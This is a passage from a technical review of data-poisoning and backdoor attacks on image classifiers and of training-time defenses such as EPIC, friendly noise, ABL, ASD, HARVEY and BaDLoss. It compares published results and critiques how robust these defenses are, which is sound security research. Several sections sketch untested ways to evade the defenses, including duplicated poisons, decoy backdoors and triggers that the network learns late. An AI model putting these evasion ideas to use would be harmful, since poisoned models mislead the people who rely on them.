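An attacker who doesn't know the defense can instead try to craft poison that works across many possible training runs. He and colleagues call their method sharpness-aware poisoning. Ordinary gradient matching aims at one surrogate, whereas this method looks for a nearby setting of the parameters where the attack works worst and aims at that:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\ell\big(\theta^*(\delta)+v;\;x_t,\,y_a\big)$$

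Here $\theta^*(\delta)$ is the model trained on the poisoned data, and $v$ is a shift in its parameters of length at most $\rho$, which is separate from the pixel radius. Poison that still works after the worst such shift should also remain effective despite some of the randomness in retraining.

Solving this exactly would be as hard as the original bilevel problem. In practice, the attacker starts from a surrogate trained on clean data and takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that most increases the attacker's loss:

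$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g_a}{\|g_a\|}$$

The attacker then computes the target's gradient at the shifted parameters and matches the poison to that gradient. This adds little computation. Also using eight surrogates raised success from 80% to 87% but took ten times as long.

The method helped most when the attacker was tightly constrained. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, it raised attack success from 73% to 80% at a radius of 16, and from 35% to 48% at a radius of 8. On CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8, success rose from 62% to 87%. Shifting the model too far was counterproductive because it no longer resembled one that training would produce. He and colleagues repeated each setting 50 times with ten targets per repetition, so these averages are more reliable than most in this field.

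They also varied the victim's training without telling the attacker. The sharpness-aware version raised the success rate from 43% to 48% against VGG-11 and from 36% to 42% against a vision transformer. Of the training methods, mixup weakened the attack most, reducing success to 58% for ordinary gradient matching and 66% for the sharpness-aware version. That difference is much smaller than the 27 points that Borgnia and colleagues' attacker gained by training the surrogate with mixup. The two studies used different training schedules, but the gap suggests that an attacker gains considerably more from knowing the defense than from preparing for several.

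## Defenses that drop isolated examples or add noise during training

Three researchers published two defenses against clean-label poisons in 2022. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposed EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), which removes training examples whose gradients are unlike any others in their class. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposed a defense that keeps every example and adds noise to it. Both defenses take far less computing time than training on simulated poisons. Both papers also argue that an attacker who knew the defense would struggle to get around it, but only the second tested this, in one small experiment.

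### A few poisons do most of the work

Yang and colleagues took sets of 500 poisons and searched for the smallest subset that would still make the attack succeed, which they call the effective poisons. Against a network trained from scratch, gradient matching needed only 8% of its poisons, or about 40 images. In transfer learning, where the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer, a different attack needed about 90%. According to Yang and colleagues, small pixel changes can bring only some photographs' gradients close to the target's. Close matches are rare when the gradient covers a whole network, and much easier to find when it covers a single layer.

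Yang and colleagues found that the effective poisons did not have unusually high losses. They tried dropping the examples with the highest loss, or the ones the network was least confident about, at several thresholds. Both filters removed many clean images but failed to eliminate the effective poisons. These results are more direct evidence than the feature distances measured by Geiping and colleagues that gradient-matching poisons can pass a loss filter.

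After a few epochs, before the attack had taken hold, the effective poisons' gradients were very different from one another, while the ineffective poisons' gradients stayed closer to their class and formed larger clusters there. Each poison starts from a different photograph, so its gradient takes a different path as it moves away from the rest of its class and toward the target's during training. The gradients can differ widely even though all the poisons imitate the same target, because gradient matching only constrains the direction of their sum.

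### How EPIC drops isolated examples

EPIC looks for isolated gradients at regular intervals during training:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids, which are real examples that serve as the centers of groups.
3. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Permanently drop each medoid that has no other example in its group.
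5. Train for a few more epochs, then return to step 2 with the remaining data.

For a class with examples $V_c$, the set of medoids $S$ should minimize

$$\sum_{i\in V_c}\;\min_{j\in S}\;\|g_i-g_j\|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. An isolated example is likely to become a medoid, because otherwise its long distance to the nearest one would add a lot to the sum. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. It also replaces the full gradient with the gradient at the input to the last layer, which costs only slightly more to compute than the loss.

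The number of medoids determines how strict the defense is. Yang and colleagues set this number to 10%, 20% or 30% of the size of the dataset. At 30%, the average group has just over three members, so many ordinary images will be alone in their groups.

Training with EPIC also provably lowers the training loss in much the same way as training on all the data, if the dropped examples contribute little to the overall gradient. The proof covers only the training loss and doesn't guarantee that the dropped examples include the poisons.

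### What EPIC achieved

The main test used 100 ready-made datasets, each with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by gradient matching at a radius of 8. The attack had a 45% success rate against an undefended ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The mildest version of EPIC cut this to 2.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. The strictest version cut the success rate to 0.7% and lowered accuracy to 87.1%. EPIC also cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, from 79% to 12%.

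EPIC worked even better in transfer learning. It cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope, which places its poisons around the target in feature space, from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

Four years later, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reran EPIC as a baseline and counted what it removed. Their transfer-learning results support the original account, since EPIC dropped about 18% of the data and caught 75% to 96% of the poisons. In training from scratch against gradient matching at a radius of 16, however, EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset but only about 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5%.

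If only about 40 poisons matter, the 60 that EPIC caught may well include most of them. But discarding 40% of the data could also weaken the attack by creating a mismatch with the attacker's surrogate. A useful control would be to drop the same number of images at random and see whether the attack still works.

### Would clustered poisons survive?

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, EPIC, but none of the attacks they ran took it into account. They argue that adapting to EPIC would be difficult because the effective poisons would have to form clusters. The attacker could optimize the poisons so that their gradients stay similar throughout training, but they expect this to require too much computation and to weaken the attack. The attacker could instead choose the original photographs so that the resulting poisons cluster. They argue that choosing similar photographs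 wouldn't be enough, because a network's loss is too irregular, and leave a more careful choice to future work.

Koh and colleagues got past filters for linear classifiers by clustering poisons, placing many copies at the same point. The difficulty that Yang and colleagues describe doesn't apply to copies, because two identical images with the same label have the same gradient at every setting of the parameters, however irregular the loss is. If one becomes a medoid, the other joins its group, and EPIC keeps both. The attacker can make these copies without extra optimization.

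The budget would probably allow it too, since two copies of each of 40 effective poisons make 80 images, well below the 500 in the main tests. The attacker would have to work out which poisons are effective, for instance by training surrogates on different subsets, as Yang and colleagues did.

This attack is untested and faces several obstacles. In the standard experiments, the attacker can alter existing images but not insert new ones. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, so the attacker might need near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video, whose gradients could diverge. A defender could also drop groups of two or three, though this would discard more clean data. Still, the argument for EPIC's robustness depends on clustering being hard, and it may be easy for an attacker who can contribute new images.

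### Finding the largest harmless perturbation

Friendly noise relies on another property of effective poisons. Liu and colleagues found that each one sits in a small region of high training loss, so slightly altered versions of the image have a lower loss. This is consistent with the failure of the loss filter, which compares an image with other images, not with altered versions of itself. The poison's gradient matches the target's within this region, and a small change can move the image out of it.

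The defender doesn't know which images need the push, so the method perturbs all of them as much as it can without changing what the network predicts. After five epochs of ordinary training, it looks for the noise $\eta_i$ for each image $x_i$ that minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\eta_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\,\|\eta_i\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\zeta$$

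Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's class probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the noisy image are from those for the original. The second term favors larger noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The limit $\zeta$ is usually 16 brightness steps per pixel. The noise is concentrated in parts of the image where large changes have little effect on the network's output. The defender computes the noise once and keeps it for the rest of training.

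The second component is random noise, redrawn each time an image enters training. In the Bernoulli version, each pixel moves up or down by 16 steps with equal probability. The other versions draw the noise from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

Liu and colleagues tested the combination against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% poison, a radius of 16 and 80 epochs of training from scratch. The attack succeeded in 75% of 20 trials without the defense and in none with the Bernoulli version, which lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes. One version of Geiping and colleagues' defense also stopped every attack, but training with it took four and a half hours.

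The defense was less effective in other settings. MetaPoison still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 45%. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 35% of trials, down from 100%, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 79%.

The optimized noise, called friendly noise, may be unnecessary when the random noise is uniform. When Liu and colleagues used friendly noise alone, at twice its usual limit, 10% of attacks succeeded. Uniform noise alone, also at twice its usual strength, stopped every attack and left accuracy at 91.6%, as good as with the two combined. Gaussian or Bernoulli noise alone lowered accuracy by about four points, so adding friendly noise does help a defender who uses either of those.

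*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) compared fixed friendly noise with fixed Gaussian noise after tuning both to similar accuracy. In one set of tests, the defender had a clean tenth of the data and perturbed the rest. Gradient matching succeeded in 2 of 20 trials against friendly noise and 4 of 20 against Gaussian noise. A backdoor attack had success rates of 37% and 36%, respectively.

### Counting noise patterns, or averaging over them

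Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker might get around the friendly noise, which comes from a known procedure, so they base their case for robustness on the random noise. With Bernoulli noise, an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so it has more than $10^{308}$ possible patterns, and the pattern changes at every training step. They conclude that an attacker would have to prepare for a prohibitively large number of combinations.

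But the attacker doesn't need a poison that works under every pattern, only one that works on average. In terms of the matching loss $B$ from gradient matching, the aim is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[B(\delta+\mu,\theta)\big]\;\approx\;\min_{\delta}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}B(\delta+\mu_j,\theta)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ are random samples of the defender's noise. The attacker draws new samples at each optimization step and follows the average gradient. The error in that average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and it depends on how much the gradient varies between samples, not on how many patterns exist. *Witches' Brew* used the same approach to make poisons that survive random cropping.

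The count of $10^{308}$ possible noise patterns is misleading. Over 80 epochs, the victim's network trains on at most 80 of them per image, yet it still learns to classify clean images. The poison only has to work for the patterns that occur in training, and a sample from the same distribution represents those well.

Sampling makes the search feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that a useful perturbation exists. Averaging over the noise smooths the matching loss, so narrow valleys where the gradients align may disappear, leaving only wide ones. Strong enough noise could leave no useful perturbation within the attacker's radius. That would be a sound reason for the defense to work, but experiments have to establish it, because the number of patterns doesn't show whether it happens.

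Liu and colleagues tested two adapted versions of the Sleeper Agent attack. The first added random Bernoulli noise to the augmentation that the attacker applies while crafting the poison, and the second also added friendly noise from earlier runs. Against the defended network, the ordinary attack succeeded 21.5% of the time, and the adapted versions succeeded 31.1% and 30.5% of the time. They judged the differences to be within the margin of error and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot succeed.

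The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The published margins of 8 to 9 points match the standard error of a success rate over 24 all-or-nothing trials, one for each poisoned dataset, so the 9.5-point increase has a standard error of about 13 points. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the adaptation could also have raised the success rate by 30 points. Liu and colleagues also don't describe changing how they trained the surrogate, although retraining it had produced the stronger attack on Geiping and colleagues' defense. Liu and colleagues' adaptive test didn't include targeted gradient matching, the attack that friendly noise had stopped completely.

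### What later experiments found

A search found no later attacks designed specifically against EPIC or friendly noise, but it was too limited to rule them out. Several groups have tested one or both defenses as baselines against ordinary attacks. One of these studies, *HINT* (2023), proposes a competing noise-based defense. The table compares results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, a radius of 16 and training from scratch. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

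| Study | Trials | No defense | EPIC | Friendly noise with Bernoulli noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 90%, 92.0% | 10%, 91.2% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 75%, 93.5% | 0%, 90.0% | 0%, 91.5% |
| *HINT* | 5 | 100%, 93.7% | 0%, 90.4% | 0%, 89.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 20 | 85%, 92.0% | 25%, 88.4% | 0%, 88.5% |
| Han and colleagues | 20 | 95%, 94.9% | 5%, 87.9% | not tested |

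Friendly noise stopped the ordinary attack in all 45 trials, while EPIC's results varied more. In most cases, the defenses reduced accuracy more in the later studies than in the original papers.

The results disagree more sharply for transfer learning. In *HINT*'s experiments, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in four of five trials against EPIC and three of five against friendly noise. The attacker poisoned 10% of the transfer set, compared with 1% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Han and colleagues also used 1% and found EPIC effective, with attack success rates of at most 15%. Fewer poisons may be isolated when a small dataset contains so many of them, which would fit the concern about clustering, but five trials are too few to confirm this.

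*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) lists a 42% success rate for Bullseye Polytope against EPIC when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network, barely below the 46% without a defense. Yang and colleagues had reported a drop from 80% to zero in their own fine-tuning test. The newer figure deserves some caution because Branch and colleagues don't state whether they ran the baselines themselves, and they cite unrelated papers for both defenses.

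Both methods lower accuracy even when the training data isn't poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, *HINT* measured 93.9% accuracy for ordinary training, 89.3% with friendly noise and 87.3% with EPIC.

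## Backdoor defenses that treat very low loss as a warning sign

Backdoor images tend to reach a low loss early in training, so filters that remove high-loss points usually keep them. Other defenses look for poison among examples with low or fast-falling losses. To evade them, an attacker has to raise the poison's loss into the normal range without ruining the backdoor.

### Why networks learn triggers early

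Photographs of cats have little in common pixel by pixel, so training steps on different photographs partly cancel out. A simple trigger looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. All the poisoned images therefore push the network in the same direction.

A linear classifier gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose the attacker adds the same pattern $t$ to every poisoned image, and let $w$ be the weights for the attacker's class, so that $w^\top x$ is the score of that class for image $x$. With cross-entropy loss, one training step raises the trigger's own contribution to the score, $w^\top t$, by about

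$$\eta\,\rho\,(1-p)\,\|t\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the poisoned fraction, and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the attacker's label on poisoned images. This ignores any overlap between the pattern and the images themselves. Twice as much poison doubles the speed, and halving the strength of the pattern cuts it to a quarter.

Experiments on real networks, which are not linear, show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues saw the early drop in loss with all nine backdoor attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. When they varied the poisoned fraction from 1% to 10% for a simple patch trigger, the loss fell faster at higher fractions.

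### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

Li and colleagues' defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), can't simply delete the low-loss examples after a few epochs. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average is near zero, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 images. ABL therefore widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses, then uses the few poisons it catches to erase the effect of those it misses. On CIFAR-10 it has four steps:

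1. Train for 20 epochs with a modified loss, called local gradient ascent.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the full dataset for another 60 epochs, to recover accuracy.
4. Spend the last 20 epochs unlearning the examples from step 2.

The loss in the first step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

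where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data and $\gamma$ is a threshold. While an example's loss is above $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label, so clean examples hover around that level.

The ABL paper argues that poisoned examples escape the threshold because their losses fall much faster. The formula pushes up the losses of poisoned examples too, so this argument doesn't fully explain the escape. Still, with a patch trigger in 10% of CIFAR-10, using the modified loss raised the share of isolated examples that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

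For the last step, let $\hat D_b$ be the isolated examples and $\hat D_c$ the rest. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The minus sign makes the network fit the isolated examples worse. This unlearning step matters because the isolated 1% of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images, while a 10% poisoning rate means 5,000 poisons, so at least 4,500 remain in the training data. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning the same images cut its success rate to 3%. All the poisons share one trigger and one label, so unlearning that association on a few hundred images removes it for the rest.

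Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 89.1% when training on unpoisoned data. ABL was less effective against Blend (16% attack success), which overlays a faint second picture on the whole image, and IAB (18%), which generates a different trigger for each image.

### A threshold that the defender can't tune

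The value of $\gamma$ matters far more than these results suggest. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested ABL against six attacks, using six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with the recommended value of 0.5. Against WaNet, an attack that bends the image slightly, ABL reduced the success rate to 2.2% with $\gamma=0$, which turns off gradient ascent. The success rate was 100% with every other value.

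Results differed on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. There, $\gamma$ values from 0.3 to 0.5 stopped five of the attacks but failed completely against the sixth, a clean-label backdoor. Only $\gamma=0$ stopped that one, but it left IAB's success rate at 100%.

Gao and colleagues report ABL's results with the best $\gamma$ for each attack, which give an average attack success rate of 2.1% on CIFAR-10. A real defender couldn't pick $\gamma$ this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. A defender who had to guess $\gamma$ would probably do much worse.

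### Splitting the data: DBD and ASD

The decoupling-based defense (DBD) tries to keep the network from learning the shortcut. It trains most of the network for 1,000 epochs without labels, so the features of a dog image with a trigger should end up near those of other dogs. It then trains only the last layer with labels, for 10 epochs. A poisoned label contradicts the features, which tends to give poisoned images a higher loss than clean ones. Finally, DBD trains on all the images but keeps labels only for the half with the lowest loss.

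DBD treats a low loss as a sign that an example is clean. Its weak point is the short stage of training with labels, which includes the poisoned data and can already plant the backdoor. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DBD kept the success rates of five attacks below 1% but left IAB's at 100%. It also took almost 13 hours, compared with less than one for ABL.

Gao and colleagues' own defense, adaptively splitting the dataset (ASD), uses both signals. It starts with a small pool of images known to be clean, ten per class, and gradually adds the images with the lowest loss. The network trains on the pool with labels and on all other images without labels. Selecting by low loss keeps unusual clean images out of the pool, because their losses are as high as those of the poisoned images.

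To recover them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy on the whole dataset, with labels, for one epoch. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after, the score of an example is

$$r_i=\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)-\ell(\theta';x_i,y_i)$$

The poison's loss drops sharply within that epoch because the trigger is easy to learn, whereas the loss on an unusual clean image drops only slightly. ASD puts the half of the data with the smallest drop into the clean pool, discards the copy and continues training. Against the six attacks on CIFAR-10, it kept the attack success rate at or below 1.7%, with an average accuracy of 93.3%.

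The defense depends heavily on having enough clean starting images. With 10 instead of 100, the Blend and WaNet attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Poisoning four of the 100 raised the success rate to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for the clean-label attack, though poisoning one to three did little harm.

The second figure is worrying because clean-label poisons have correct labels, so someone choosing the starting images by eye could miss them. In these experiments, the attacker poisoned a quarter of the target class. If the defender picked ten images from that class at random and overlooked the triggers, the chance of getting at least four poisoned ones would be about 22%.

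### HARVEY learns the backdoor on purpose

ASD and DBD try to build a model of the clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that it is easier to build a model of the backdoor. Their defense, HARVEY, trains a reference network to recognize poison and little else:

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs and take the half of the data with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new reference network on that half, then make it unlearn the other half. Use it to divide the whole dataset again, take the lowest-loss half of the suspicious part, and repeat for 20 rounds.
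3. Return to the reference network from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary images, and use it to rescue clean images that the last one flagged by mistake.
4. Train the final network on the data that remains.

The share of poison in the reference network's training data grows from round to round, so the backdoor gets stronger while the network loses its ability to classify clean images.

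HARVEY measures loss with reverse cross-entropy, which for an example with label $y$ equals

$$C\,\big(1-p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(y\,|\,x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the label and $C$ is a constant. The loss always lies between 0 and $C$, so HARVEY can use $C/2$ as its cutoff. An example is suspicious if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half.

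Zhao and Wressnegger say this loss separates poison from clean data better than ordinary cross-entropy does. But both losses depend only on the probability of the given label and fall as it rises, so they rank examples in the same order, and only the cutoff can make a difference. When Zhao and Wressnegger switched HARVEY to ordinary cross-entropy, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90%. That version used a cutoff of 5.0, which flags any example whose label gets a probability above 0.7%, so it would discard many more clean images.

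When WaNet poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, HARVEY removed all but about 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images, but also discarded roughly 2,400 clean ones. Accuracy barely fell. The whole defense took 57 minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary training.

### Two laboratories, two sets of results

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four older defenses, including ABL and DBD. Gao and colleagues had tested ABL and DBD against some of the same attacks, and both studies used an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives the attack success rates after each defense.

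| Dataset and attack | ABL, Gao and colleagues | ABL, Zhao and Wressnegger | DBD, Gao and colleagues | DBD, Zhao and Wressnegger | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 1.6% | 6.59% | 0.7% | 99.91% | 0.58% |
| CIFAR-10, IAB | 5.1% | 6.32% | 100% | 83.23% | 0.77% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 2.2% | 55.81% | 0% | 15.27% | 1.22% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 0.5% | 97.70% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| GTSRB, IAB | 0.6% | 11.32% | 100% | 99.31% | 0.01% |
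| GTSRB, WaNet | 0.4% | 99.92% | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

HARVEY stayed below 2% in all of Zhao and Wressnegger's main comparisons, which also included a smaller network and Tiny ImageNet. Its result for WaNet on another architecture, VGG-11, was 2.15%.

The figures for ABL are harder to interpret. Both groups tried the same six values of $\gamma$ and kept the best, yet one found that ABL stopped WaNet on traffic signs and the other found that it had no effect. The tests used different target classes and poisoned fractions (5% for Gao and colleagues, 10% for the other group), but neither difference obviously explains a gap of 99 points. Network size also mattered. On a smaller network, Zhao and Wressnegger's version of ABL cut WaNet's success rate on traffic signs to 5.56%.

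Each group was also testing a rival to its own defense and may have put less effort into making it work. The safest conclusion is that ABL and DBD are unreliable. The low figures for HARVEY and ASD come only from the groups that invented those defenses. Zhao and Wressnegger left ASD out of their comparison because it needs clean data.

### Why blended and warped triggers overlap with clean data

In these tests, Blend overlays a picture of Hello Kitty on the whole image at 10% opacity. Li and colleagues suspect that ABL struggled with Blend because such a faint pattern is hard to tell from ordinary background variation in clean photographs.

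WaNet moves each part of the image by a small distance instead of adding a fixed pattern, so the resulting change in the pixels depends on what the photograph shows. The pushes that different poisoned images give the network during training therefore reinforce each other less than they do with a patch. WaNet also adds training images that have other, random distortions and correct labels. The network then can't rely on distortion in general as a signal and has to learn one particular distortion, which is harder.

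Clean data also contributes to the overlap. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) point out in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* that some classes are easier than others and have lower average losses. The 1% of examples with the lowest loss may therefore include ordinary images from an easy class. ABL then unlearns those images, which lowers accuracy. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the best version of ABL in Gao and colleagues' tests had a clean accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 93.6% without a defense.

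Chen and colleagues use ABL's modified loss only to pick a small set of likely poisons and a larger set of likely clean images. They then find the parts of the network that react most differently to the two sets, and sort the remaining data by those reactions. On CIFAR-10, this caught 99.95% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean images. This defense depends less on the loss, but it relies on internal features, and Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) have designed attacks against defenses that do.

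### BaDLoss watches the whole loss trajectory

Some triggers take longer to learn than ordinary features. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, tracked the loss on images poisoned by several attacks on CIFAR-10. The model learned some attacks faster than clean data and some more slowly, and others showed both patterns at different points in training. Images poisoned by the Narcissus attack had a higher loss than clean images until the tenth epoch and a lower loss after that. A filter that uses the loss from only one epoch could miss them.

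Their defense, BaDLoss, therefore records the loss of every example after each epoch, for the first 30% of the usual training time. The resulting list of losses, $s_i$, is the example's trajectory. The defender also has 250 examples known to be clean. BaDLoss finds the 50 whose trajectories are closest to $s_i$ and computes the score

$$a_i=\sum_{g\,\in\, N(i)}\ln\big(\|s_i-s_g\|_2+\varepsilon\big)$$

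where $N(i)$ is the set of those 50 examples and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The defender discards the 40% of the data with the highest scores and retrains. Unusually high and unusually low losses both raise the score, so BaDLoss combines the two kinds of loss filter.

Alex and colleagues ran each attack separately and also planted several backdoors at once. With one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 79% without a defense, 81% with ABL and 4% with BaDLoss. Even a simple patch trigger succeeded 92% of the time against ABL, although Li and colleagues had reported 3% for this type of trigger. With seven attacks at once, the average success rate against BaDLoss was 8%.

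BaDLoss did less well on traffic signs. Single attacks succeeded 33% of the time on average, and a trigger made of blended random noise succeeded 67% of the time. The defense also discards many clean images. It removes 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, but the seven attacks together poisoned only about 8%, so at least 16,000 of the discarded images are clean. In the single-attack tests, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

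### A trigger designed to get past ASD

Of the four papers that proposed ABL, ASD, HARVEY and BaDLoss, only the one on ASD tested a trigger shaped to resist the defense's own score. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data and the architecture but doesn't control training. Since ASD looks for examples whose loss drops quickly, and a small gradient means a small drop, the attacker trains a clean surrogate with parameters $\theta$ and looks for a trigger $t$ that gives the poison small gradients:

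$$\min_{\|t\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i+t,y_a)\big\|-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_j,y_j)\big\|$$

The first sum covers the poisoned images, with the attacker's label $y_a$, and the second covers the clean ones. The published formula omits the norms, but it needs some measure of size. The trigger covers the whole image, with a perturbation radius of 32. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended network and 1.4% against ASD. Gao and colleagues suspect that the trigger transferred poorly from the surrogate to the network that ASD trains.

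If they are right, we learn little about ASD from the test. The 99.8% is evidence that the trigger works as a backdoor, which is unsurprising for a fixed pattern of that strength, but not that the poison had small gradients anywhere except on the surrogate. One could check this by measuring how far the poison's loss fell during ASD's one-epoch test. If it fell as far as that of any other backdoor, the disguise had already failed before ASD was tested against it.

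The objective's second sum is supposed to make clean images look more like poison, but it has no effect on the search because it doesn't contain $t$ and the surrogate's parameters are fixed, making it a constant. The first sum is smallest when the clean surrogate already assigns the attacker's label to the triggered images. The attack therefore optimizes the pattern to fool one finished network, whereas ASD computes its scores on a network that changes throughout training.

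Gao and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained partly without labels, as ASD's network is, and the attack's success rate stayed below 5%. This is better evidence that ASD resists adaptive attacks, but an attacker could go further by running the full defense on a poisoned dataset, saving the network at many points and shaping the trigger to work on all of them. Retraining the surrogate with the defense produced the strongest attack on Geiping and colleagues' method.

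A second attack moved the triggered images toward the target class in the network's feature space, so that ASD would assign the attacker's label even to images whose labels it had removed. The attack succeeded 1.5% of the time. It also used a single trained surrogate, and Gao and colleagues again attribute the failure to poor transfer.

The first trigger was much more effective against the other defenses. At a radius of 4, ABL reduced the attack's success rate to 0.8%, but at 8, 16 and 32 it succeeded more than 99% of the time. DBD worked up to a radius of 16 and failed at 32. ABL's failures may not be due to the trigger's design, since ordinary triggers also reached 100% success when $\gamma$ had the wrong value.

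### Decoys

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who adds many copies of one clean image. A network learns the copies as easily as a trigger, so the attacker hopes HARVEY will misclassify them as poison. The defense kept the success rate of five attacks below 1.2% and WaNet's at or below 2.57%. Clean accuracy dropped to between 88% and 92%.

This is a mild test because the copies don't disguise the real poison, which the network still learns quickly. HARVEY also has no fixed quota of samples to flag, so it can flag both the copies and the poison, though this means flagging some extra clean data as well.

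The same trick might work better against ABL, which isolates exactly 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, 500 images that are even easier to learn than the poison would fill that 1%, and ABL would then unlearn the wrong examples. Alex and colleagues make a similar point about datasets with several backdoors, where the examples from one attack can have all the lowest losses and leave the other attacks unnoticed. An attacker could exploit this by planting a crude backdoor as a decoy.

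### A trigger that the network learns late

The more direct approach is to make the trigger slower to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the poison's loss above their threshold, but they didn't know how to do this without controlling the training process, and left the question open. They argue that ABL is robust because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack.

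However, the attacker only needs the backdoor to work at the end of training, and ABL chooses its examples after 20 epochs, then trains on the full dataset for another 60. If the network barely learned the trigger in the first stage and learned it fully in the second, ABL would not isolate the poisoned images, and the last 20 epochs would unlearn harmless ones.

HARVEY has a similar gap. If the poison were still in the higher-loss half after the first 20 epochs, the reference network would unlearn the trigger instead of learning it, and the poison could pass into the final training data. ASD would measure only a small drop in loss over one epoch and could accept the poison as unusual clean images. These attacks are untested, and avoiding the lowest 1% of losses is much easier than staying out of the lower half.

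An attacker can control how quickly the model learns a trigger without interfering with the victim's training procedure, by using a fainter pattern or poisoning fewer images. Alex and colleagues found that the random-noise trigger on CIFAR-10 was harder to learn than clean data at low poisoned fractions and easier at high ones. At some fraction in between, the poisoned images' average loss should resemble that of clean images for at least part of training. The researchers concede that BaDLoss may struggle against an attacker who chooses the fraction to achieve this.

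They didn't run such an attack. They describe a version that treats trigger optimization as a bilevel problem, solved by repeatedly simulating training, and dismiss it as needing too much computation to matter in practice. That may be true of the full optimization, but trying ten different poisoning fractions takes only ten training runs, and an ordinary run on CIFAR-10 took Zhao and Wressnegger about half an hour.

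Matching the average might not be enough against BaDLoss, which compares individual trajectories over many epochs. Li and colleagues are also right that a trigger can be too weak. In Alex and colleagues' tests without a defense, faint stripes succeeded only 19% of the time on CIFAR-10. The random-noise trigger succeeded 99.99% of the time at the fraction they used. Whether a late trigger is a practical threat depends on how far an attacker could lower that fraction before the backdoor stopped working.

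## Adversarial training against datasets poisoned throughout

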